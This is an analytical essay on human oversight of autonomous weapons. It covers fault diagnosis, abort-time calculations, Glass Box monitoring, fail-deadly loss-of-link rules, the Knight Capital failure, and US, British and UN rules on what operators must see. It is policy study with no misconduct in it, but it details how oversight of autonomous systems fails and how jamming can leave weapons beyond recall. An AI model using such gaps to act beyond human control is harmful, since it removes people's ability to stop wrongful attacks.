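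A replay that reproduces the fault narrows the search for the cause but may not reveal it. Engineers might confirm that the network labels a particular van "radar" every time and still not know which other vans it would mislabel.

### How a wrong diagnosis leads to blame and bad repairs

When investigators can't see what happened inside a weapon, the operator's role is often the easiest to document. The console shows that she had 37 seconds and didn't abort, so the inquiry may conclude that she was inattentive. If her screen showed only "radar, 0.99", more vigilance training would do little for the next operator, who would see the same label. The Army board that recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director also focused on one person's role, although the equipment had contributed.

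The Maritime Executive's account of the June boat accident shows how easily a person can be blamed. Its word "inadvertent" suggests that a person sent the command by mistake, but software can also send a command that nobody intended. If someone pressed the wrong button, covering it might help, but a cover would not stop a program from sending the command to the wrong boat.

In South Africa, the gun swung just after technicians had repaired it, so suspicion could have fallen on them. Checks found sheared pins in other guns, which made a wider fault more plausible. Replacing gun 124 alone would have left those guns in service. The board recommended inspecting the guns before further training, redesigning them for safer handling and testing them again before the army accepted them. These recommendations covered the whole fleet, although Young's question about end-stops also deserved a public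 answer.

Engineers can also repair the wrong part of a machine. Suppose an old target list caused the attack on the van, but they blame the network and retrain it with more pictures of vans. The new version passes every image test, but identification was not the problem, and the weapon still uses the old list. Successful flights may then strengthen the engineers' belief that they fixed the fault. If a fault appears on average once in 200 flights and the repair did nothing, an army still has about a 78% chance of completing 50 flights without seeing it.

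A fuller log doesn't always clear the operator of blame. It might show that the image reached her screen in time but she never opened it. The army would then have reason to look at her training and workload, and at why the image wasn't already open.

### Can a "Glass Box" find the fault?

Investigators can learn something about a weapon without understanding its network. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Verdiesen (2024) applies the Glass Box approach, which monitors a system's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings. In the interpretation stage, people turn broad values into observable requirements, and in the observation stage they check whether the system meets them. For the munition, "protect medical sites" might become "no strike within 200 metres of a listed clinic", which anyone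 with the list and the point of impact could check.

Verdiesen simulated a version of this oversight, with planning before a flight and an evaluation afterwards. She argues that meaningful human control is not enough, partly because people can't intervene after launching an autonomous weapon. That is true of a munition that has lost its link, but too broad a claim for supervised weapons. She also values accountability as a way to learn from past actions. An evaluation after the flight is useful for that, though it comes too late to help the people in the van.

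The approach works with opaque networks and secretive vendors because the army needs neither the source code nor an explanation of the weights. How well it locates a fault depends on where the army places the checks. Monitoring only what enters and leaves the whole weapon would confirm that the munition hit a van but not show which stage failed. Checks between stages would be more useful. Comparing the chosen object's position with the point of impact could expose a guidance shift, and comparing its label with the target list could expose a bad selection rule.

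The other three causes are harder to catch. An old target list would pass if the checker used the same list, so the checker needs the commander's written orders. A convincing false radio signal or a misidentified van would also pass unless the requirements called for independent evidence, such as an image from the reconnaissance drone. Even then, the Glass Box could direct engineers to the identification stage but couldn't show why the network confuses vans with radars. To find out, they would still have to test the network with altered versions of the munition's images, which may be lost if it exploded without transmitting them.

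## How does poor visibility hinder stopping a fault?

Investigators can take months to find out why a munition hit a television van. An operator who sees such an attack coming has seconds to act, and a crew still launching munitions of the same type has minutes. In that time, they need to learn enough about the fault to choose an action that stops the harm, even if they don't learn the full cause.

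### Is there time to abort?

An abort succeeds only if the operator's whole response takes less time than the munition needs to reach its last abort point:

t_notice + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_transmit < d / v

Here d is the munition's distance from its last abort point when the first sign of trouble appears, and v is its speed. Diagnosing means working out what is wrong, deciding includes any call to a commander, and transmitting includes the delays in both the video and the command.

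Suppose a munition flies at 50 metres per second. Its operator takes 8 seconds to notice a warning, 12 to diagnose the problem and 6 to decide, and the link adds a 3-second delay, so she needs 29 seconds to stop the attack. A warning 1,500 metres before the last abort point gives her 30 seconds, which is just enough. If the warning comes at 500 metres, she has only 10 seconds and runs out of time 2 seconds into the diagnosis.

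A better view can warn the operator earlier and also shorten her response. A display line reading "camera only, no radar signal" might cut her diagnosis from 12 seconds to 2. But her whole response would still take 19 seconds, so the line alone wouldn't make up for the late warning.

A margin of one second is also too small. If her average response time is 29 seconds, and her times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, she will meet the 30-second limit only about 55% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, she needs about 39 seconds, so the warning must come almost 2 km before the last abort point.

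People can respond much faster when they are already watching a clear picture. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an attack in April 1999, during the Kosovo war. The crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters suspected there was a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, he turned the weapon towards an empty field.

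He had taken nine seconds at most. He didn't know why the coordinates were wrong, and he didn't need to, because seeing a church was reason enough to stop. He also had direct control of the weapon and somewhere safe to send it.

### When every munition has the same fault

Aborting one attack doesn't prevent the next if the fault is in software that all the munitions share. Suppose a crew launches one munition every two minutes, starting at minute 0. Each flies for ten minutes and then attacks, and a faulty update makes half of them attack the wrong object. When the crew stops launching, it cancels any launch due at that moment. A recall, if one is possible, immediately reaches all the munitions still flying.

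If the crew has only footage of the strikes, it learns nothing before minute 10. One bad strike could come from a single defective munition, so the crew watches several more and stops at minute 20. If the munitions also send the image each label was based on, the crew might notice lorries labelled as radars and stop at minute 8, before any munition has struck.

| Crew stops at | Munitions launched | Expected wrong attacks without recall | Expected wrong attacks with recall |
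|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 20 (strike footage only) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Minute 8 (identification evidence) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Each minute of delay adds 0.25 wrong attacks on average. Once the strikes have begun, five munitions are always in the air, so recalling them prevents 2.5 wrong attacks, as many as stopping ten minutes earlier would. Delay does more harm when launches are more frequent. At one launch every ten seconds, each extra minute would add three wrong attacks.

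These figures are averages, and a shared fault can produce results far from the average. If the fault appears only over snow, all ten munitions might attack wrongly on one day and none on the next.

Rare faults are harder to notice from strikes. If one attack in 20 were wrong and the errors were independent, the crew would have only a 23% chance of seeing an error in the first five strikes. Images of the objects a munition identifies give the crew more chances to notice a fault, because the munition may label dozens of objects before it attacks one. But a crew that is busy launching may not look at the images.

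### Knight Capital's wrong repair

A crew that notices a fault in time can still choose the wrong remedy. The American trading firm Knight Capital did so on 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. Before a new service opened on 1 August, a technician copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order, without testing the code again. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders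 for the new service activated the old code on the eighth server.

When the market opened, that server sent orders continuously, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

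After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these positions had come from.

The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They understandably suspected the new code, since the trouble began on the day the new service opened. In one attempted repair, they removed that code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whichever code was at fault, but the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to do that.

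An army could make the same mistake with a target list. Suppose an update that removes television vans from the list reaches seven of eight launchers. Munitions from the eighth begin to hit vans, and the crew blames the update and restores the old version everywhere, so munitions from all eight launchers now attack vans. If the display showed the software version beside each strike, the crew could see that every wrong attack came from the launcher that had missed the update. Without that information, the crew would be safest to stop launching before changing anything.

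The comparison with Knight has limits. Knight could stop all its orders by disconnecting, though it would lose some business. But a crew can't recall a munition that has lost its link, and a base that switches off its guns may lose lives. Also, nobody was jamming Knight's systems or trying to trick it into shutting them down.

Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop the orders, although their task was in other respects easier than a weapon operator's. Their program followed written rules that engineers could read, and the size of the position clearly showed that something was wrong, whereas a strike on the wrong lorry can look like a success.

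Knight's wrong repair had a precedent in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down. Operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, because a repair tag covered its indicator light, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Scharre writes that some of their corrections were wrong in retrospect, although they acted on the best information they had.

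### Ways to stop a weapon

Some methods of stopping a weapon depend on a person seeing the fault, and others work when nobody is watching.

| Method | What people must see at the time | Does it work without a link? | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator abort | The wrong target, before the last abort point | No | A genuine target escapes; the munition comes down somewhere else |
| Fleet-wide suspension | Signs that several weapons share a fault | It can stop new launches, but can't recall munitions in flight | Troops lose every weapon of that type at once |
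| Expiry by time or area | Nothing | Yes, though an area limit needs a reliable position | Good attacks end along with bad ones |
| Self-deactivation | Nothing, if the weapon detects the fault | Yes | Needless shutdowns; undetected faults continue |
| Loss-of-link rule | Nothing, though the crew must know the rule | Yes | Jamming can disarm the weapon, or leave it attacking beyond recall |

An operator abort is the most selective method because it can stop one bad attack and leave the rest alone, but it also depends most on visibility and a working connection. In 2016 Scharre pointed out that the crews of supervised weapons were on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon, had wired connections to it and could physically disable it. The operator of a distant munition has only a software command, and the hack or fault that causes the wrong attack may also block that command.

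A fleet-wide suspension requires less precise knowledge. The crew needs to know that several munitions have hit vans, but not why. The loss of the F/A-18 when Patriot launchers came off standby showed that a crew also needs to know what will happen when the suspension ends.

Suspending a weapon does the most harm when it is defending people. Suppose the crew of a base's anti-missile gun thinks there is a 20% chance that the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down friendly helicopters. Switching the gun off for ten minutes would leave the troops undefended. If there is a 1% chance of an attack in that time, and the attack would kill ten people whom the gun would have saved, switching it off causes 0.1 expected deaths.

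The danger of leaving the gun on depends on whether a helicopter comes within range. If there is a 5% chance that one carrying four people will do so, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 0.05 × 4, or 0.04, so the troops are safer with the gun on. If the crew can see a helicopter approaching, the 5% becomes nearly 100% and the expected number of deaths rises to about 0.8. The crew should then switch the gun off, even though it has learned nothing more about the fault.

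A partial stop can sometimes avoid this choice. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases. According to Scharre, it automatically creates a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and a person also checks every target. The rest of the sky stays defended, as long as the system tracks the friendly aircraft correctly.

Limits on time and area work without anyone watching the weapon, but they block correct attacks as well as wrong ones. In the launch example, an eight-minute limit on flight time would have prevented both the five wrong attacks and the five correct ones.

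Self-deactivation can be more selective, as with the earlier check that two sensors agree, but only for faults that designers anticipated. A safety device can also fail. At Three Mile Island, an automatic safety valve opened as intended to relieve pressure, but then failed to close and let a third of the cooling water in the core escape.

If a weapon loses its link, a rule that its designers chose earlier decides what it does. Scharre distinguishes three such rules:

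- A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that people have already authorised, and doesn't use lethal force to defend itself.
- A fail-dangerous weapon follows the same rule for attacks but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- A fail-deadly weapon may find and attack new targets without approval.

A fail-safe rule would let an enemy use a jammer to protect a radar from the radar-hunting munition. A fail-deadly rule would prevent that, but jamming would also block a recall, leaving the crew in the launch example with the higher number of wrong attacks. The crew has to know which rule applies, because a munition that has stopped communicating may be harmless or may still be searching for a target.

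### How much harm can a weapon do before people regain control?

Scharre judges the risk of an autonomous weapon partly by its "damage potential", the harm it could do after failing and before people can correct it. That harm depends on the warhead, the surroundings, the speed of attacks, the ammunition, the range and the delay before anyone can intervene. A weapon that seldom fails can still have a high damage potential.

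He compares weapons that might all use the same seeker to find radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, so a faulty seeker has many more chances to find a wrong target. Operators can decline to launch more of either weapon, but they may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. Each Harpy can hit only one target, whereas a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all.

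Suppose such a drone carries six missiles and a fault makes it attack one wrong target every four minutes, starting four minutes after the fault begins. It would make three wrong attacks if people regained control just after minute 12, and six if they never did. Twenty drones with the same fault would make 60 wrong attacks in the first case and 120 in the second.

As with Patriot, rare errors add up when there are many friendly units. Scharre uses a one in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly unit, which would produce about 100 such attacks in a million encounters.

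He therefore wants a person to authorise each attack wherever possible, to keep one error from leading to many. He argues that people make different mistakes, so thousands of them are very unlikely to fail in the same way at once. This protection is weaker when they all see the same false label, because operators who have learned to trust the software may approve the same wrong targets, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

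Scharre believes that human control prevented more Patriot shootdowns in 2003. A day after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked onto his aircraft, which suggests that the danger had not passed. But human control did not prevent the second shootdown, and nobody can know how many aircraft a Patriot without human control would have shot down.

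Militaries have their own reasons to want a human fail-safe. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that autonomous weapons could attack their own side much faster than weapons that wait for a human decision.

### Can tight limits contain a fault nobody understands?

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argues that constant supervision is often unnecessary. The report comes from the Center for a New American Security, the American think tank that also published Scharre's report. Work argues that limiting a weapon to one class of target, a small area and a short time restricts the harm even when nobody can see or explain an error.

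Work's clearest example is CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War. It sat in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at any it detected. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them.

The mine relied on its software to identify and ignore surface ships, so a fault in identification could have removed that protection. Keeping friendly submarines away would have protected them whatever the software did.

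Work also argues that requiring people to be able to deactivate every weapon at every step would be impractical. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions that each find and attack a vehicle within seconds. Supervising them individually would take 40 operators. Work fears that such a requirement could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might harm more civilians.

Having 40 munitions is a good reason not to supervise each one, but it isn't a reason to leave the target area unwatched before release. If the dispenser had a camera and a link, one operator could still cancel the whole attack at that point. An unguided bomb can't be recalled either, but it doesn't search for a target.

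Another of Work's examples shows that limits are not always enough. LOCAAS was an American munition for finding missile launchers that could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of mistaken attacks was too high, especially in larger areas and on longer missions. The alternatives were to search a smaller area or add a data link. Work says that a data link could have solved the problem, but at extra cost and with new vulnerabilities.

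Limits should also cover faults that designers haven't thought of. The SEC criticised Knight for its response to an earlier failure in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't consider more broadly whether the firm could block erroneous orders whatever their cause.

One such limit would be a cap on munition launches. Suppose the crew in the earlier example may launch only three munitions before someone has reviewed their strikes. The third munition hits at minute 14, and the review ends at minute 20. The expected number of wrong attacks falls from 5 to 1.5, even if the crew can't recall munitions, has no images of the labels and doesn't know the cause. But the crew would also have launched only three munitions in those 20 minutes, instead of ten munitions. It could accept that when hunting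 radars that aren't threatening anyone, but perhaps not when troops nearby are under fire and need the other seven.

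## What do military and international rules require operators to be shown?

A crew can suspend launches on its own authority but can't add a picture to its screen, because the army settled what the screen shows years earlier, when it wrote the requirements and bought the weapon. Rules about displays therefore mostly affect designers and buyers. The US Department of Defense has had such rules since 2012, Britain issued broader ones for military AI in 2024, and diplomats in Geneva have drafted an international text. All of them call for weapons that people can understand, but they specify little about what an operator must see before the weapon hits a particular target.

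### From "traceable" to "transparent" feedback

The US Department of Defense directive sets rules for the interface so that operators can make informed decisions about attacking targets. The 2012 version required the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give "traceable feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The US Department of Defense's 2023 version keeps these requirements but replaces "traceable" with "transparent". It also adds an example of an understandable interface, one that clearly indicates which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. Such an interface would have shown the Patriot director in 2003 what his order to bring the launchers to "ready" would do.

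Neither version defines "traceable" or "transparent", and the directive doesn't explain the change. In ordinary use, traceable feedback can be followed back to its source, which suggests a record, while transparent feedback is easy to see and understand at the time. If the drafters meant the words this way, the new wording helps the operator more than the investigator, because a screen could show the operator the correct mode without keeping a record of it.

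The 2023 version partly makes up for this elsewhere. It requires the technologies and data sources in hardware and software to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It also provides for collecting data from systems after their initial operational testing. But it doesn't expressly require an event log that records each decision and survives the weapon's destruction.

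The new clause requires that people be able to explain the weapon's technologies and data sources. It does not require them to explain individual outputs, or to explain anything to the operator. An engineer who can describe how the munition's network works and where its training images came from could satisfy the clause, even if nobody can explain why the network labelled a television van "radar". A stricter reading is possible, since the camera that supplied the image is arguably a data source too.

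The clause also requires only what is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of an unintended attack. That is reasonable, because operators need less explanation of a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea than of a munition over farmland. But it lets each programme decide how much is appropriate.

### Which stages, and for whom?

The directive doesn't define "system status". Its glossary describes an operating state as a variable reflecting the status of the system, which suggests that status means things like the system's mode. A screen that showed the munition's mode, battery and radio link would give feedback on its status without showing what it was about to attack.

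The directive's most relevant rules concern limits and deactivation. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attacks within a time that matched what commanders and operators intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. The 2023 version added geographic area and other constraints. These rules govern what the weapon does, and would not oblige a designer to show the stored search area on a map, where the operator could see that it was in the wrong place. Similarly, the directive requires a clear procedure for deactivating the weapon but doesn't require the screen to show how long the operator has left to use it.

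No interface rule mentions ground the weapon has not searched, the image a label is based on, bystanders near a target or the result of a strike. The rules' stated aim of informed decisions suggests that an operator should see some of this, and a conscientious designer would include it. But a contractor could leave it out and still argue that the system met the rules.

The directive also doesn't make clear who counts as "relevant personnel". The phrase could mean the operator, the commander, a maintenance engineer or an investigator, who need very different information. The directive is clearer about training, which must help operators and commanders understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. That knowledge is useful before launch, but an operator won't know from training alone that a sensor has just failed.

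The 2012 version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be designed so that, if communications failed, it would not choose and attack new targets by itself. The 2023 version omits this rule, but it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that may attack only targets an operator has selected. Neither version expressly requires an autonomous weapon to have a live communications link.

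The 2023 glossary lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, and designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures. This definition could help operators because it means a display that misleads a trained operator can be a fault in the weapon system as well as a mistake by the person using it.

### Who checks the interface?

Before the American military fields an autonomous weapon, three senior officials normally have to verify that trained operators can readily understand its interface. They also review the weapon before formal development. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

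Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles would probably qualify. The interface rules still apply to exempt weapons, but the ordinary purchasing process has to enforce them. The exemption makes sense for urgent defence, but it covers the kind of weapon whose displays and software investigators criticised after the 2003 shootdowns.

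The vague wording may be deliberate, because one directive has to cover guns, missiles, boats and drones. It makes Pentagon officials responsible for turning its general aims into "concrete, testable requirements". One requirement might be that at least 95% of trained operators can correctly state the weapon's mode from its display. If 59 operators were tested and all of them were right, testers could be about 95% confident that the display met the standard. If fewer than 95% of operators could read the mode correctly, the chance of all 59 being right would be less than 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

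Outsiders can't easily find out whether officials have written good requirements. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

American targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Joint Staff's April 2026 revision isn't classified, but the military hasn't released it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Bloomberg, which reviewed the changes. NDTV carries Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

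Displays would matter more if AI initiated actions while people monitored them, as the doctrine envisions, because a person has to learn something about a target to start an attack but can let one proceed without learning anything. The passages that Bloomberg quotes don't specify what these people should see. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

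The doctrine also suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate it. That would help an operator if the screen showed her where the sources disagreed. If the software resolved the disagreement before displaying the result, she would see only one label, presented as certain, the problem Davidovic describes in data fusion.

A strike during the war with Iran shows why such disagreements matter. The Pentagon is investigating an attack that hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that American forces mistakenly struck the girls' school, which was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sources, such as online maps, could flag anomalies for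 a person to review. A rule requiring that check would help the person approving a strike more than a general demand for transparency would.

### The overdue American revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons and called for annual reviews after that. No revised directive seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

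The revision might stress the same qualities as the memorandum, which calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list explainability. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. That definition should support giving operators a live view, since they need to see an attack to correct it. The memorandum also aims to stop companies from materially changing AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval, which could spare operators unannounced updates that change a weapon's weaknesses.

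The Pentagon has meanwhile been expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November on a new military command for uncrewed systems, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo also sets deadlines for creating robotics career fields and nominating a commander, but none of the milestones Vincent reports concerns the directive.

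Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. An ally might respond to an accident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which he thought would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing one. He asked six questions about accidents, allies and civilian protection, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, but none about what operators will be able to see. He requested answers by 26 June and had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

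The Pentagon has said publicly that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. One official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Another told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

The Pentagon's directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which might mean careful planning before launch. The Pentagon may well keep a person in every decision to attack today, but the directive doesn't require it to. Even if it did, that person could be shown only a label.

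Congress could make some of these policies law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, though NOTUS notes that it doesn't define that judgement. The draft would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of AI safety tests with Congress. Incident reports would give people outside the department evidence about how operators and displays perform. In early October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the final bill as undecided.

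Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022 as a Pentagon official, is less worried than Gallego about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thinks it could be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that new inventions can make a policy on this technology outdated within six months. That is a good reason not to set screen layouts in law, but a weaker reason not to require that operators be shown basic information such as the weapon's mode or the picture behind a label. Operators will need that information whatever network the weapon uses.

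### The British approach

Britain's main rules are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a Ministry of Defence publication usually called JSP 936. It covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, and applies five ethical principles that the ministry announced in 2022. Under the principle of understanding, the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must include ways for them to do so.

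This principle is more useful to an operator than the American clause on technologies and data sources because it refers to outputs. The label "radar" is an output, so a British designer would find it harder to argue that a general description of the network was enough. But the words "appropriately" and "relevant" leave the same gaps as in the American directive. A project team still has to decide whether the operator needs to understand the label during the attack, or whether it is enough for an engineer to be able to study it afterwards.

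### The UN experts' text

The UN expert group had to work by consensus, so any determined objector could delay agreement on a phrase. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* for the group's 2026 sessions gave it the task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

The group's drafts covered several matters that affect operators:

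- People should be able to understand the weapon's interface. This describes how the information appears, not what it includes. "Radar, 0.99" is perfectly understandable and may be wrong.
- People should be able to anticipate the weapon's effects. This mostly concerns set-up.
- People should be able to deactivate the weapon. For the munition's operator, this is useful only if she can recognise a bad attack before the last abort point.
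- Operators should have training, which can teach them the weapon's usual mistakes but can't show them the one it is making now.
- States should reduce the risk of automation bias. A lecture on the subject might count as compliance, although instructions to check carefully did not help participants in the 2025 experiment.

Paragraph 39(c) of a July 2026 draft also called for traceability and explainability. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but the text was not yet public. Human Rights Watch recorded that the final version dropped explainability, but it is less clear whether traceability remained.

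Losing explainability does not have to remove anything from an operator's screen, because a system can show an image, a countdown and a sensor warning without explaining the network. But states lose an argument they could have used to demand the reasons for a label. Losing traceability as well would mainly hurt investigators.

The group also disagreed about how firmly to word the duties in its draft. Box IV of the draft listed measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots, in its statement *Box IV* (2026) to the March session, asked the experts to delete that phrase because the campaign wanted the measures to become legally binding. A weapons buyer under pressure to cut costs would find it easier to drop a recommended practice than a legal duty.

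### Binding rules or existing law?

The text went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Support for a treaty had been growing. By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to begin negotiations based on the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument.

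Before the conference, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes both plans.

The conference agreed to a weaker mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". During its two-year mandate, the expert group can recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

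Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

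The United States, Russia and some other states argue that existing law is enough. The law of war already obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. A commander who lacks the information to meet these duties should not attack, so the law already indirectly requires that information, as Trabucco argued about Article 36's list. General duties also adapt easily to new technology, and a treaty that the main military powers refused to join would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons.

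Supporters of a treaty can answer that general duties don't specify what a designer should put on a screen. The law of war applied to the Patriot crews in 2003, but they still lacked suitable displays. National policy is more specific, but governments can change it quickly. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite a directive that had taken effect three years earlier. A treaty would be harder to weaken and would apply to every state that joined.

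Precise wording may matter to the operator as much as legal status. A designer could meet a binding duty to provide an "understandable" interface by showing her only the target's label. A voluntary standard that required the image, the failed sensors and the time left to abort would help her if an army followed it. In its proposals, the ICRC asks for reliable identification. This is somewhat precise because testers can measure it, but a low error rate in tests doesn't show the operator when a particular label is wrong.

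The table compares the rules by the stages they cover and by whether testers could check that a weapon complies.

| Text | Stages it clearly covers | Stages it leaves open | Could testers check the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 directive | Set-up, through limits on time; engagement, through deactivation; system status throughout | Detection, identification, selection, assessment | Partly. They can try the deactivation procedure, but "traceable" and "readily understandable" need definitions |
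| US Department of Defense, 2023 directive | As in 2012, plus limits on area and a clear division of actions between operator and system | Detection, identification, selection, assessment | Partly. They can ask operators what the system will do next, but "transparent" and "explainable" need definitions |
| Targeting doctrine, 2026, as NDTV reports it | Identification, through comparing data; human monitoring in general | What people must see at any stage | Not from the published passages |
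| White House memorandum, 2026 | None by name; monitoring and correction in general | All six | Not until officials write standards for monitoring |
| JSP 936, 2024 | None by name; outputs in general, which would include labels and chosen targets | Which outputs the operator must see, and when | Only after a project decides who must understand what |
| UN experts' drafts, 2026 | Set-up, through anticipated effects; engagement, through deactivation; interfaces and training in general | Detection, identification, selection, assessment | Partly. They can try deactivation and measure automation bias, but the drafts set no pass mark |
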